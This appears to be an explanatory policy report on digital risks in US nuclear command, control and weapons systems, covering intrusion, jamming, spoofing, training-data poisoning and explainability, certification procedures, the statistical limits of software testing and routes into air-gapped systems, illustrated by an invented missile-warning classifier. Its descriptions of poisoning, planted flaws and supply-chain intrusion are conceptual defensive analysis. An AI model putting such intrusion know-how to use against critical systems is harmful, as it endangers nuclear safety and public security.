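# Digital Risks in Nuclear Weapons Systems: Assessing Intrusion, Jamming, Spoofing, Data Poisoning and Explainability

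## What the digital systems do and where the list of risks comes from

Digital risks in nuclear weapons systems are the ways software, networks and electronic parts can stop a nuclear force from working, mislead its commanders, or let an outsider interfere with it. They arise wherever a nuclear-armed state uses computers to watch for attack, carry orders or guide a weapon. The United States is replacing its nuclear forces, many of which date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most of the replacements contain new digital parts. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, listed five kinds of risk that such parts should withstand before they enter service.

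Nearly all the public evidence is about US systems. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, found some public information on these systems but very little on those of any other nuclear-armed state.

### One warning and one order

The nuclear enterprise consists of the weapons, delivery vehicles, warning sensors, command networks, laboratories and suppliers that sustain a nuclear force. The American delivery vehicles, known as the triad, are intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects them to the president. Its systems detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*,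 say it has more than 250 components. The military services added to it over decades, each for its own purposes and without an overall design, and integration often lagged.

Suppose a ballistic missile leaves its silo in Asia. Within minutes, an infrared satellite in geosynchronous orbit detects the heat of its engine and sends the readings to a ground station, where software and people work out whether the source is a missile. Ground-based radars track the missile in the middle part of its flight, and their data either support the satellite's report or cast doubt on it. The assessment goes to the command centers, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the operations center of US Strategic Command in Omaha, and from there to the president. Cortino and Murphy recall that the first Soviet intercontinental missile could already reach the United States in under thirty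 minutes, so a president who wants to act before impact has only the time left after detection and assessment.

An order travels the other way. The president decides, and the command centers put the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short formatted order to the forces. The message can go out over land lines and undersea cables, through military communications satellites, or from command aircraft built to keep working if the ground centers fail. Crews in the silos, submarines and bombers receive it and carry it out. One network that carries these messages, first fielded in 1963, used floppy disks until 2019.

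Computers are involved at every step of both journeys. Unal and Lewis listed thirteen areas in which an attacker might gain access to them. These include obvious ones, such as the links between command centers, and ones that are easy to overlook, such as the weather data used in targeting, the navigation data a submarine uses to determine its position, and the equipment in laboratories and assembly plants.

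### The always/never requirement

Designers of nuclear forces must meet the always/never requirement. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use and must never go off by accident or without the president's authority.

Digital faults can defeat the "always" half even without an enemy. The US Air Force's Minuteman III missile sites have been switching between main and backup power when they should not, which wears out the equipment. In the B61-12, a new version of an old nuclear bomb, an electrical part passed every system test, but engineers doubted it would still work in 20 or 30 years. Replacing it cost up to $700 million and caused a delay of almost two years. An enemy can cause failure more directly by jamming the radio link that carries the order, overloading the computer that relays it, or tampering with the guidance data so that the weapon flies to the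 wrong place.

The "never" half fails digitally if crews take a forged order for a real one, or if an intruder or a software fault reaches the controls of the weapon. Read literally, the requirement does not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. The order is valid and the crews obey it properly, but the result is a nuclear war that began by mistake. *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (Dumbacher, 2021) warns that "spoofed" information in a crisis could lead to a tragic decision to use nuclear weapons. For warning systems, always/never therefore needs a companion requirement that the information reaching the leader is true, or at least that the leader knows how far to trust it.

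The two halves also conflict. A receiver that rejects every message with a damaged character is more likely to stop forgeries, but also genuine orders sent through interference. Cortino and Murphy call this a difficult balance, and digital parts do not remove it. Unal and Lewis point out a new problem that digital parts add, which is that a state may not know in peacetime whether someone has already entered its systems, and this uncertainty can itself affect decisions about deterrence.

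### What NTI counted in 2020

The list of five risks comes from the NTI study *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020), which uses no classified material. Its main sources are the budget requests of the Air Force, Navy, Space Force and Department of Energy for fiscal years 2020 and 2021. It also draws on reports by congressional agencies, contractors' statements and 17 interviews with specialists in the spring and summer of 2020.

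The sample drawn from the budget documents covers 46 programs in or related to nuclear modernization. Of these, 41 (89 percent) were gaining new or upgraded digital components, and 11 (24 percent) were gaining automation or machine learning. All eight Navy programs and all six Space Force programs had digital additions, as did 23 of the Air Force's 25 and four of the Energy Department's seven. Automation was most common in the Navy, where five of the eight programs had it, and absent from the programs of the Energy Department, which looks after the bombs and warheads themselves.

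The 41 are budget programs, not weapons, and a program counts whether it is getting a few new displays or is an entirely new missile. In a later summary, Dumbacher wrote of almost 90 percent of "weapons systems", which is looser than what she and Stoutland measured. They acknowledge gaps in the sample. Many NC3 systems do not appear in the budget data as separate programs, so the count is least complete for the networks that carry warnings and orders. Energy Department documents were scarcer than the Pentagon's. The study also left out laboratory facilities, factory control systems and the digitization of manufacturing, all of which are part of the nuclear enterprise and can give an attacker a way in.

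The figure of 11 needs even more caution, because one column in the table combines process automation with machine learning. Process automation, as Dumbacher and Stoutland define it, follows "if this, then that" rules, while machine learning finds statistical patterns in past data. The automatic switch that will replace the troublesome power equipment at the Minuteman sites is automation, and they rate it as low-risk because its failure would not affect the launch controls. They place software that sorts early-warning data near the top of their risk chart. At most 11 programs in the sample were therefore adding machine learning, and the true number may be much smaller.

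They found no plan for a "dead hand", a system that could launch weapons without a human decision. They also quote Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who strongly favored military AI in general but made an exception for nuclear command and control. But the budget requests included limited roles for machine learning in NC3, such as cyber defense of the Navy's nuclear communications. These roles are consistent with Shanahan's exception if he meant only launch decisions, but not if he meant the whole network.

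Two smaller findings matter to anyone who has to judge a new part. Public documents for at least four of the 46 programs described no program-specific cybersecurity measures, and those programs relied on department-wide ones. Nearly half of the programs would serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which raises the danger of entanglement, where an attack on one looks like an attack on the other.

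### What has changed since

The counts describe plans, and those plans have since changed. None of the public sources from 2025 and 2026 repeats the survey, so the 41 and the 11 cannot be updated from them. The sources do show what happened to some of the largest programs.

Early warning has changed most visibly. In 2020 the Space Force aimed to launch the first of its new infrared warning satellites, called Next-Gen OPIR, by 2025 and finish the constellation by 2029. Albon (2025), in *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported that the first launch had slipped to 2026. In April 2026 the sensor manufacturer, RTX (2026), announced that it had delivered the second sensor and that the first satellite was complete. This is the company's account of its own work, and a completed satellite still has to be launched and work in orbit. Albon (2026), in *Space Force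 Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on October 1 that the service had moved the last two satellites of the oldest generation, the Defense Support Program, into a graveyard orbit while it was still preparing to field the new architecture. The first Defense Support Program satellite was launched in 1970. For now, the service relies mainly on the generation in between, the Space-Based Infrared System.

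The design has changed as well as the dates. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that the request includes no money for the two new satellites that were to watch the northern polar region. The Space Force now expects satellites in low and medium orbits to cover that region. The House Armed Services Committee disagreed and put $415 million back in its draft of the annual defense bill.

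The new satellites are to feed a ground processing system called FORGE. Dumbacher and Stoutland found the clearest plan to use machine learning on warning data in this system, which is open to outside developers. A Raytheon executive compared it to a smartphone running other people's applications. ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems Completes Payload Component Delivery for Space Force NGP Program* still lists FORGE as a program under way but does not mention machine learning. The case that American early warning will rely on machine learning therefore rests on plans from 2020, not on any confirmed deployment.

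The land-based missiles are further behind. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, will make its first flight in March 2028, about four years late, according to *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Air Force has been more hopeful, but part of the difference is that the two dates refer to different tests. The Air Force expects a test from an open pad in 2027, while GAO's date is for a full flight from a silo, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Among other unsolved problems, the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design or the measures for tracking its development. Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

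Such delays are normal. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a capability in the Pentagon's major acquisition programs has risen to more than 12 years. A digital part that passes a security review at the design stage will therefore face attackers who are a decade or more ahead of those its reviewers considered. It will also have to work with much older equipment, and some old systems will need upgrades to communicate with new missiles or aircraft, even though the old systems will be retired before the new ones are fully in service.

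### Machine learning and the example classifier

Developers train a machine-learning program by giving it many examples, usually with the right answers attached, instead of writing out its rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples well. The program then makes predictions from data it has not seen before, and these can be trusted only to the extent that the new data resemble the training examples.

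The simplest form of machine learning is fitting a straight line through points on a graph. Neural networks are at the other end of the range. They can have millions of adjustable numbers and can recognize a cat in a photograph without being told what a cat looks like. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that small changes in the data can produce wrong answers, that a system that works in one setting may not work in another, and that people often cannot tell which features of the data drove the result.

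One invented component, a classifier, will illustrate the risks. It is not FORGE or a reconstruction of any real program, and it has no connection to any weapon. It takes infrared detections from warning satellites, each a series of brightness readings with a time and a position, and sorts them into missile launches and other heat sources, such as the forest fires and volcanic eruptions that the retired satellites also picked up. Its developers trained it on past detections that analysts had labeled. It gives each new detection a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, it alerts the human watch officers, who compare the alert with other sensors and decide what to report.

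The classifier can err in two ways. If it misses a launch, leaders lose warning time, which endangers the "always" half. If it flags a fire as a launch, it puts false information on the path to the president. Lowering the threshold for flagging a launch reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because launches are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can produce a large share of false alerts. In a hypothetical year with 10,000 detections, 20 of them launches, a classifier that caught every launch and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other detections would raise about 30 alerts, a third of them false.

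### The five risks, and two other ways of dividing them

Dumbacher and Stoutland attached their list to a recommendation that the administration and Congress agree on minimum standards of security and reliability for digital systems. They set no figures, and they introduced the risks as ones that the standards should "include, but are not limited to". In their order, with the example classifier added, the five are:

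1. Intrusion, including the use of vulnerabilities. Someone gets into the classifier's software, perhaps through a supplier's update.
2. Loss of access in peacetime or crisis, including jamming and denial of service. Interference drowns the satellite's signal, or a flood of traffic ties up the ground computer, and the watch officers see nothing.
3. Corrupted, spoofed or poisoned information. An attacker alters genuine readings, or sends false ones that seem to come from the satellite, or tampers with the training examples so that the classifier later errs in a way he wants.
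4. Explainability, above all of the logic inside automated or machine-learning applications. The score is 0.97 and no one on duty can find out why.
5. Engineering or management problems that come from fitting new tools into the existing enterprise. The classifier passes every test alone, then misreads the time stamps of an older ground station.

Two years earlier, Unal and Lewis had offered a shorter list of methods that could affect a decision to launch. Data manipulation alters the information that missiles and their operators receive. Cyber jamming disables a system through denial of service. Jamming usually means radio interference, which NTI treats separately. Cyber spoofing creates false information that looks genuine to the recipient.

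Computer security has long used a triad of properties to protect, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Unal and Lewis instead list ways to attack a system, and the NTI list mixes attacks with properties to protect.

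| Dumbacher and Stoutland | Unal and Lewis | Security triad |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | No separate entry | Can damage all three properties |
| Loss of access | Cyber jamming | Availability |
| Corrupted, spoofed or poisoned information | Data manipulation, cyber spoofing | Integrity |
| Explainability | No entry | No entry |
| Integration problems | No entry | No entry for the cause; the effects can damage integrity or availability |

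The table shows that the NTI list has no separate entry for confidentiality. A spy who copies targeting plans and changes nothing would count only as an intruder, although submarines depend heavily on secrecy for their safety. The Chatham House trio also omits theft, but Unal and Lewis warn elsewhere in the paper that stolen data could reveal the layout of facilities and details of staff. Forgery does not fit the triad neatly, because a spoofed message can arrive complete and unaltered. Some textbooks therefore add authenticity as a fourth property.

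Other gaps are specific to NTI's wording. The list names poisoning, which happens before or during training, but not adversarial inputs, which are crafted to fool a classifier after training. Dumbacher and Stoutland do describe that danger in their text. Their executive summary also mentions interference with the physical security systems that guard the weapons, which the later list omits. None of the three schemes covers operators who trust the machine too readily, a problem Unal and Lewis discuss as automation bias. It could cause a system to fail even if the system had passed on all five counts.

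The remaining risk, a lack of explainability, differs from jamming and data poisoning because no attacker causes it. It arises when nobody understands how a neural network reaches its results. Dumbacher and Stoutland include it because a false alarm could be catastrophic if people could not understand why it occurred, and Dumbacher adds that false alarms have happened before. They also quote JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, which says it is hard to think of all the possible errors of a machine-learning application in advance. If testers cannot list all the errors beforehand, someone will have to recognize the others as they happen.

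An explanation of the classifier's score would be most useful to a watch officer in the minutes between a satellite detecting a launch and the missile coming into radar view. After that, she can use radar to check whether there is a missile, so she has less need to know how the classifier reached its score. Until then, she has the score, the raw readings and whatever other satellites show, and it would help to have a reason she could check, such as "the brightness rose like a rocket's, but the source has not moved." Explanations also matter after a false alert, because the same alert could come from poisoned training data, a spoofed signal or an ordinary fault, and these call for very different responses, from retraining the classifier to treating the incident as an attack by another state.

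## Setting the standard a system must meet

Dumbacher and Stoutland named five risks but set no pass mark for any of them. Whoever judges a component against their list has to set the pass marks before testing starts, because testers who already have results are tempted to treat them as good enough. Snyder and Heitzenrater (2024), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems*, a report for the research organization RAND, give another reason to start early: designers fix a system's architecture early, and changing it later is costly or impossible. If nobody asks in the first year whether one broken link may silence the whole system, the designers will have decided that without meaning to.

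The written standard should state which functions matter, what happens when each fails, and which attacker the system must withstand. A short table can list the functions and failures for the example classifier.

| What the classifier must do | What happens if it fails | What the standard must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Flag missile launches | Leaders lose warning time | The largest acceptable share of missed launches |
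| Leave other heat sources unflagged | False information starts toward the president | The largest acceptable number of false alerts a year |
| Deliver each score in time | Officers get the score too late to use it | The seconds allowed from detection to score |
| Show when it has stopped working | Officers mistake a dead program for a quiet sky | How soon a fault must appear on their screens |
| Keep its threshold and training data secret | An enemy learns which launches it would miss | Who may read them |

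The figures should be based on the consequences of errors, which makes them strict. Suppose commanders will tolerate one false alert a decade. In the hypothetical year with 10,000 detections, 20 of them launches, the classifier could then wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of the other detections, a hundredth of the error rate assumed earlier. The standard must also set limits for false alerts and missed launches together, because a developer who had to limit only false alerts could do so by raising the threshold until the classifier flagged almost nothing.

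### Which attacker to assume

A requirement that a system be "secure" can be tested only if it specifies which attackers the system must withstand. The Defense Science Board, which gives the secretary of defense independent advice, sorted attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Those in tiers I and II mostly exploit known weaknesses, those in tiers III and IV have the skill and money to discover new ones, and those in tiers V and VI can create them, for example by getting a flaw into a product while its supplier is still designing or making it. According to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013), creating weaknesses can take billions of dollars and many years, and only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do it at the time.

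The choice of tier changes what the classifier's developers have to do. Against tier II, they can get much of the protection they need by promptly repairing every published flaw in the software they use. Against tier IV, they must assume that someone will get in through an unpublished flaw, so they also have to limit what an intruder can reach. Against tier VI, the flaw may already be in a chip or a set of training examples when it is delivered, and a scan for known weaknesses will not find it. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) already addresses this danger by requiring protection against parts with malicious content that could override a weapon's controls or degrade its functions.

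The Board considered it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every military system from the most advanced attackers, so it wanted the Pentagon to concentrate on the nuclear strike forces and a separate set of conventional ones. A nuclear component should therefore be judged against the toughest opponent on the Board's scale, a "full spectrum" adversary that combines cyberattacks with all its military and intelligence capabilities. Such an enemy could bribe a technician, jam the satellite link and alter the classifier's software within the same hour. The classifier might withstand each of these attacks alone but fail when they are combined, so the standard should specify combinations as well as single attacks.

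The tiers describe attackers as they were in 2013, but a component may stay in use for decades. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses foreign threats to nuclear weapon systems every year. A standard that refers to the latest assessment will stay current longer than one that lists the threats known when it was written.

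### Nuclear certification in the Air Force

The US Air Force has long had a formal procedure for certifying that equipment is fit for use with nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), such certification is meant to ensure that equipment does not expose a weapon to abnormal conditions, send it unintended signals, or help anyone send it unauthorized ones.

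Several offices share responsibility for certifying a system. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, the acquisition program manager must first obtain design certification, which can require four approvals. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center checks that the equipment is compatible with the weapon. The Air Force Safety Center, acting as the independent agency, certifies that the design is safe. A surety group drafts the safety rules for the weapon system, and an under secretary of defense approves them. Another office approves the technical orders, the written instructions that crews must follow.

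The command that will use the system then obtains operational certification by training the crews, screening them for reliability and inspecting the first unit. The Air Force keeps a master list of certified items, and crews may use only those items in nuclear operations. An item must be recertified after any modification that could degrade nuclear surety. This process suits a loading crane better than software that needs monthly security patches, because each patch may require recertification.

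Software that is critical to nuclear safety goes through a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis or a similar independent review. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* defines the analysis as one done by an organization that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Analysts check that the program performs its critical functions correctly and look for unintended functions that could violate nuclear safety. Finding unintended functions is harder. A tester can quickly confirm that a command produces the right response, but analysts have to trace every path through the code, including paths not covered by any requirement, to show that nothing else produces it.

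The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) already required this analysis for critical software. The rules around it are still changing. The current certification instruction cites a later edition of the military standard, 1822B, and the detailed criteria are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) announced a new version for later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 version, with changes from 2022.

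The example classifier might fall outside these certification requirements. The U.S. Air Force standard defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, people and special transport vehicles. A program that sorts satellite data in a warning center does not clearly fit any of these categories. A separate directive covers the safety of nuclear command and control, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to such a program. Evaluators would do better to apply the useful parts of certification themselves, above all the independent analysis, than to assume that the Air Force has already done so.

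### What networks did to the process

In December 2016, Government Executive quoted Werner Dahm, chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, asking how far existing certification models apply to "modern, network enabled systems". The Board studied his question the next year. By then, the Air Force had not certified a new nuclear system since the B-2 bomber in the early 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Certifying the Nuclear Fleet in a Cyber World*.

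The Board recommended that the Air Force develop cybersecurity policies and procedures for nuclear systems, give the certifying offices enough resources, and pay more attention to the reliability side of surety. It also wanted the Air Force to work with the National Security Agency on a "calculus for cyber resiliency", including a quantitative analysis of how an attack would affect the mission. The secretary of the Air Force gave her staff 30 days to produce a plan to carry out the recommendations, and they met the deadline.

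Certification procedures that start when someone proposes a modification need to change, because a computer can become unsafe while nobody touches it and they will not detect this. A certified crane stays as the inspectors left it until someone modifies it or it wears out, but a certified computer on a network receives data from other machines, whose owners update them on their own schedules.

The surety standards also support the Board's point about reliability. The Department of Defense lists four, all beginning with the word "prevent". They are meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate use without authority, inadvertent use, and unauthorized access. The department also says that the nuclear mission must be reliable, but none of the four standards tests for reliability. A classifier that missed every launch would satisfy all of them. Because they cover only the "never"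 half of the always/never requirement, the classifier's standard must include a separate requirement for the "always" half.

The 2024 edition made one digital change. The fourth standard used to require only adequate security for the weapons, and it now covers unauthorized access "by physical or digital means". In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording does not take effect until the department and the services publish the rules that implement it. The Air Force's March 2026 amendment to its certification instruction does not appear to implement it, since the amendment dealt with web links, a tracking tool and administrative updates.

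Snyder and Heitzenrater studied the same problem for the Air Force as part of a project on certifying Sentinel. They found that program offices rely too heavily on the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's procedure for selecting and checking security controls, and largely apply it after engineers have finished the design. Once a system is in service, the local units that monitor it lack approved tools made for it. Policy does not generally require these units to report cyber incidents to the program office, so the people responsible for a certified design may never learn of an attack on it. The findings are based on a review of policy and literature and the researchers' own experience of Air Force programs, not a survey, so they do not establish how common each failing is.

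They want contracts to state specific, measurable security outcomes. They also hold that the security of a weapon system always involves "unquantifiable uncertainties", because it depends on undiscovered vulnerabilities and on what enemies do next. These positions are compatible if the contract sets measurable requirements for the design. An engineer can check whether the watch officers' display keeps working when someone disconnects the classifier, but can't measure the probability that a foreign intelligence service will break in next year. After 18 months and more than 50 briefings, the Defense Science Board had similarly reported finding no metric that could directly determine or predict the cybersecurity of a given system.

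### The numerical limits for accidental detonation

For accidents, by contrast, nuclear safety has had numerical standards for more than half a century. They followed years of alarming accidents, several of which Weaver describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. In one bomb, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

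Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes that by the late 1960s the agencies involved were calculating the odds in ways that nobody could compare. It was unclear whether a figure referred to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some analysts assumed that an accident had already happened, while others multiplied in the chance of having one. In 1968 Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, settled the matter with limits that became known as the Walske criteria. The Department of Defense manual still contains them, without his name:

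- In normal storage and operation, the probability that a warhead detonates prematurely before launch must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the high explosive goes off at any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

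The first limit is less extreme than it sounds. In a hypothetical stockpile of 4,000 warheads, it allows about a one in 250,000 chance that at least one detonates in this way during its lifetime.

The limits' omissions matter more for digital systems. The first two limits cover malfunctions of the warhead's own components "in the absence of any input signals" except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. If an intruder made a launch computer send a warhead the correct arming signals, the resulting explosion would not count against either limit. Meeting the Walske criteria therefore does not show that the computers connected to the weapon are secure.

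Sandia's safety engineers concluded that far too few weapons had been through accidents to establish these figures by counting, so they examined how components behaved in abnormal conditions. They found that circuit boards melted and shorted, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They therefore based weapon designs on three principles that make the odds easier to argue for. Isolation surrounds the vital parts with barriers against stray energy. Incompatibility gives the arming signal a form that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that the vital parts stop working before the barriers fail. The one-in-a-million claim rests on the physics of a few simple parts that engineers can study one at a time, and a large computer program has no such parts.

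### How much clean tests can prove

An ordinary program produces the same error every time it receives the same input in the same state, and unlike a switch, it does not wear out. Its failure rate is therefore the share of inputs on which it fails, weighted by how often each occurs in service. To estimate this rate, a tester draws inputs at random from those the program will receive in service and counts the failures.

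Suppose a program completes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make a run without failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

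Supporting a claim of one failure in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The same rule shows why Sandia could not solve its problem by counting accidents. If 30 weapons had been in fires and crashes without a nuclear explosion, that record would have been enough to rule out only a detonation rate above roughly one in ten.

The classifier would need the following amounts of real data, using the hypothetical year from before.

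| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1 in 100 launches | 300 launches | 15 years |
| It wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 other detections | 300,000 other detections | 30 years |
| It wrongly flags fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million other detections | 300 years |
| It misses fewer than 1 in a million launches | 3 million launches | 150,000 years |

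If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. If the developers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

Testers could simulate the launches instead. Computing time is no obstacle, since three million launches at one a second would take 35 days. But a simulated launch contains only what its designers know about launches, and the classifier is most likely to fail on something they did not know. Even with real data, the trials may not be independent. If a satellite records the same forest fire 500 times in one night, those records are closer to one trial than to 500.

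*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, applies this reasoning to programs that must almost never fail. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a figure associated with aircraft controls, the rule of three requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years.

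Butler and Finelli also argued that combining separately written versions of a program does not avoid the need for so many trials. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a thousand trials. If the failures are independent, all three versions fail together once in a billion trials, and each team needs only a few thousand tests. But separate teams can misread the same requirement or make mistakes on the same difficult case, which would be a common-cause failure. Independence therefore has to be tested, and testing it to one in a billion takes as many trials as testing the three programs together.

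This argument applies only to extremely low rates. Testers can reasonably hope to complete 3,000 trials without a false alarm, so a standard can require a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand to be shown by testing. If the standard requires one in a billion, developers will have to derive the figure from a model, whose assumptions nobody can check by testing.

### An attacker who chooses the inputs

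Even three billion trials without a failure would not measure the risk of failure under a deliberate attack. The rule of three applies when inputs come from the same distribution as those in the tests, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random.

A program that reads a 64-bit number might work for every value except one. There are about 18 billion billion values, so three million random tests have about one chance in six trillion of hitting the bad one. The program would almost certainly pass, and its true failure rate is far below one in a billion, yet anyone who knows the bad value can make it fail at will. A tier VI attacker could plant a flaw like this so that it survives testing. Red teams, which play the attacker with permission, search for such weaknesses more cleverly than random testing allows, but a search that finds nothing does not yield a failure rate.

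The Walske criteria avoid the difficulty by excluding unexpected signals, but a standard for the classifier cannot do this because the classifier is used to interpret signals from outside, some of which an enemy may have produced.

### What can replace a number

The best substitute is usually to limit what the component can do. This is the software version of isolation, and Snyder and Heitzenrater want contracts to include design standards of this kind, which they call "cyber separability". For example, the classifier might have a data link that runs only toward the officers' display, no connection to any weapon, and no ability to delete the raw readings. An intruder who took full control of it could raise false alerts or hide launches, but do nothing else. An engineer can verify these limits from the wiring and the code without knowing who might attack. The limits only contain damage and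 don't help the classifier recognize a launch. They also weaken when someone adds a convenient connection years later.

For a few small pieces of software, a formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. Mathematicians write a precise specification and show by logic that the program always meets it. They might prove that any score above the threshold produces an alert on the officers' screens, or that the program rejects a message with an impossible time stamp. Such a proof would have exposed the odd value in the 64-bit example. But the specification may itself be wrong, and the proof assumes that the processor and the other software underneath behave as described, when a supply-chain attacker may have altered them. Proofs also become much harder as programs grow. The classifier's main task cannot be proved correct in this way because nobody can write down in logic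 which patterns of infrared light come from missiles, which is why its developers used machine learning.

Independent analysis, such as the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, can cover larger programs. Reviewers who did not write the code and will not profit from its approval check it for things it should not do. They can still misjudge what they find, especially if an attacker has disguised a flaw as an ordinary mistake, and they may share the developers' assumptions if they trained in the same places and work from the same documents. This kind of review also helps little with a neural network, because inspecting its parameters one by one will not reveal an unintended function.

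None of these methods covers the whole system, so engineers combine them in a structured argument, often called an assurance case, which divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the classifier, the main claim might be that a false alert cannot reach the president on the basis of the classifier's output alone. That would depend on two smaller claims: that officers always compare an alert with another sensor, and that the other sensor's data do not pass through the same computer. Drill records would support the first claim, and a wiring audit would support the second. The format lets a reviewer see where the gaps are, and it suits the layered approach of the Department of Defense, whose manual says its safety measures provide acceptable but not absolute assurance. Officials must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

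An assurance argument can also be well organized and wrong. The developers usually write it, and they look for evidence that supports their claims. If they forget a claim, the omission is hard to notice. In the example, both smaller claims could be true while the two sensors relied on the same faulty clock, and the argument would look complete to a reviewer who had not considered the clock. Reviewers can reduce this danger by asking the developers what observation would show each claim to be false, and by sending back any claim for which the developers have no answer.

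## Testing against intrusion

An intruder can reach a weapon that has no internet connection, because every system receives parts, software, maintenance and data from elsewhere, and any of them can provide a way in. Program offices often answer questions about intrusion by saying that their weapon isn't connected to the internet. Several officials did so in interviews for GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit of how the Pentagon protects its weapons from hackers, and they may well have been right about the connection.

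### Routes into an isolated system

An intruder's earliest opportunity is in the factory, where someone at a chip plant or software company can add a hidden function to a product before the customer installs it. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for NTI, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) note that secure foundries make many of the key parts of nuclear weapons, but that the parts in NC3 should not be assumed immune to tampering. In a separate article, Stoutland adds that most chips in military systems are ordinary commercial products from global supply chains. It is unclear how often anyone tampers with them. His main example is a Bloomberg report that people used bribes or pressure to get chips altered at Chinese manufacturers, but the American companies involved strongly denied it.

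Maintenance equipment can also carry malicious code. A technician's laptop may pick it up at the depot and pass it on when it is plugged into a weapon that has never been connected to a network. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains the warheads and bombs, takes account of this risk. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), NNSA's working definition of the information technology in a nuclear weapon includes equipment that connects to the weapon for testing or support.

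Owners have to install software updates, because refusing them would leave known flaws in place. A system accepts an update because it comes from the supplier, so an intruder who has broken into the supplier can add their own code to a correctly labeled update, and the customer's defenses will let it through.

People with physical access to a system can bypass its air gap. Pentagon testers distinguish insiders, who have physical access and a password, from "near-siders", who have only physical access, such as visitors touring a Navy ship. One system in GAO's 2018 audit kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. An insider may also compromise a system by mistake, for example by plugging in an infected memory stick.

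Finally, an isolated computer still depends on other machines. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention the electric grid, which defense officials do not control. Fire suppression and cooling run on small industrial computers, and an intruder who shuts down the cooling will soon shut down the server. Intruders can also get in through radio and radar receivers, because software has to process whatever signal arrives.

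The example classifier is open to all of these. Its server contains commercial chips, and a contractor services it with his own laptop. The developers deliver a new version twice a year. Watch officers and cleaners can both reach the room. The classifier also needs a stream of data from the ground station to work.

### Listing the parts and mapping the connections

An assessor begins by listing every piece of hardware and software, since nobody can check a part they don't know about. For the classifier, the list would include the server, its operating system, every third-party software library, the trained network, and the tools analysts used to label the training examples.

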